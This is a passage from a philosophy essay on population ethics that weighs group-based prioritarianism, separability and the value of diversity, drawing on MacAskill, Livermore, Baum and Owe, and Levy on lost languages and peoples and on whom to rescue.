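The second part restricts which groups count. Roughly, a group counts if its defining feature helps to explain large differences in welfare. Race and gender can qualify, but the first letter of a surname does not. For harder cases, the proponent would consult our judgements about which transfers between groups make the world better. Nobody thinks a person deserves extra help for belonging to the group of people exactly as well off as Bob, so that group doesn't count.

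This is a reasonable way to develop a philosophical theory, but people can't use the theory to settle a dispute about fairness, because they have to agree on what is fair before they can draw the groups. It also lets an optimizer raise its score by reclassifying people.

Even when people agree on how to divide humanity into groups, the measure can give harsh results. The proponent imagines a few extremely well-off royals and an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. A rare resource could either double the welfare of the whole population or add one mediocre life to the royal group. If *g* flattens out enough, adding the royal counts as better. The square root isn't flat enough, since doubling a group's welfare always raises its value by 41%. But if *g*(*W*) = *W*/(*W* + 1), and the royals have a total welfare of 100 and the masses a million, one more royal with a welfare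 of 1 adds almost 200 times as much value as doubling the welfare of the masses. The proponent suggests either finding a better way to add up welfare within a group or accepting the result.

### Weights that depend on strangers

On all these theories, how much a person matters depends partly on people they may never meet. Under group prioritarianism, it can even depend on the dead. Suppose Asim, an Egyptian, and Brandon, who isn't Egyptian, are equally well off, and someone has one chocolate bar to give. If ancient Egypt had a golden age that left Egyptians with more total welfare than everyone else, the theory implies that Brandon should get the chocolate. The theory's proponent sees this sensitivity to history as an advantage, because reparations are meant to make up for past injustice even when the descendants of victims and oppressors are now equally well off.

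Philosophers call a theory separable if adding the same unaffected people to two populations never changes which of the two is better. MacAskill argues that no theory that values variety can be separable, because variety consists of differences between lives. In Forethought's draft, he says his own view usually departs from separability only slightly. Two small populations rarely overlap on the map of possible types, and when they don't, their values add up. Where they do overlap, late saturation keeps the effect small. He compares the total view of welfare to Newtonian mechanics, which is accurate under normal conditions and fails only in unusual ones.

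Tobias Häberli, commenting on Forethought's forum summary, objects that it is fair to test a view with extreme cases. One of the draft's own arguments against the total view is that it implies a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives, and that isn't a normal situation either. He also finds it strange that the value of our actions could depend on whether distant aliens have similar experiences, which we probably can't find out.

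A measure of survivors can use only part of MacAskill's reply. Even the second copy of a person should add little to the measure, so the discount has to start long before the number of copies is astronomical. Suppose a person has an exact copy on a distant server. Killing the person doesn't lower coverage while the copy exists, but it lowers coverage by a whole person if someone deleted the copy the day before. The killer might not know whether the copy still exists, and the victim's wish to go on living is the same either way.

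For people without forks, the reply works well if the measure has a high cutoff, because no stranger is similar enough to affect their weight. The reply doesn't work for indices based on relative abundance, where a million copies of one person reduce everyone else's contribution.

### What dies with a people

Distinctness may still have value. Livermore imagines a society that sends ships to colonize distant stars, each carrying a million frozen embryos. It can build many ships that carry the same million embryos, split as identical twins are, or fewer ships that each carry a different million. He assumes that the identical colonies would contain more total welfare and that the colonists wouldn't mind having near-duplicates elsewhere. He still sees a reason to prefer the different colonies, because they would contain a greater range of human experience. This choice seems less unfair than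 the one about medicine, because it concerns who will come into existence rather than who will be rescued.

Baum and Owe (2022), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, also find that variety has some value of its own, though possibly less than other values. In one of their thought experiments, the universe is about to be destroyed and only the contents of a space capsule will survive. If the capsule had room for three people, Baum and Owe would choose a more diverse three, provided that everyone's quality of life would be the same. Three people survive either way, so choosing for variety doesn't reduce the number saved. But someone who resembles the people already chosen is less likely to get a place, so giving everyone equal status might require a lottery.

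The loss of a people or a way of life is a stronger reason to value distinctness. Livermore counts the loss of languages, religions and worldviews as a loss of ways to experience the world, and cites an estimate that 90% of today's languages will be extinct or severely endangered within a century. He considers the extinction of the Neanderthals a grave loss for the same reason. Adding more speakers of the surviving languages would not bring back a lost one, however well their lives went.

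Baum and Owe discuss a thought experiment in which Levy imagines an "assimilation machine" that painlessly turns members of a disadvantaged minority into members of the majority culture. The minority members consent and may be better off afterwards. Nobody dies, so the headcount stays the same, but the loss of the minority culture still seems bad.

Levy argues that the value of diversity can't fully explain this reaction, because in a world with many cultures, losing one reduces diversity only slightly. If each of about 7,000 languages counts equally, losing one lowers the total by 0.014%. So part of what people mourn must be the particular culture. A diversity score also allows new kinds of variety to make up for those that are lost. Livermore accepts that valuing varied experience gives some reason to create entirely artificial forms of it, but people who had lost their language would hardly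 see a new kind of digital mind as a replacement.

Keeping a way of life going also requires saving a community that shares it, so saving a small representative sample of people wouldn't be enough. If only one speaker of each language survived, none of them would have anyone to talk to in their own language.

### How bad a loss is and whom to save

Suppose two disasters each kill 10,000 people. In the first, the victims are scattered across the world. In the second, they are the last 10,000 members of a people, and their language dies with them. Someone can think the second disaster is worse because it also destroyed something its victims shared, without thinking that any of them mattered more than a victim of the first.

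A measure can record deaths and lost peoples separately. If it instead gives each member of a small people a higher weight, it adds the value of the culture to the value of the person. It then treats people as more worth saving because their culture is rare, and they would lose the extra weight if they left that culture.

Judging that one loss is worse also doesn't settle whom to rescue. A doctor with too little medicine can believe the death of the small group would be the greater loss and still toss a coin, because every patient has an equal claim to treatment. Livermore thinks variety could more plausibly outweigh equal treatment when the decision mainly affects who will be born. His example is a scarce fertility treatment, though the would-be parents who didn't get it could still complain of unfairness.

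Someone who believes we should always bring about the best outcome will reject this separation, and an optimizer that only maximizes a score can't make it. If losing the small group would lower the score more than losing the others, the optimizer gives the small group the medicine every time. To give the other patients an equal chance, it would need a rule about rescues that the score could not override.
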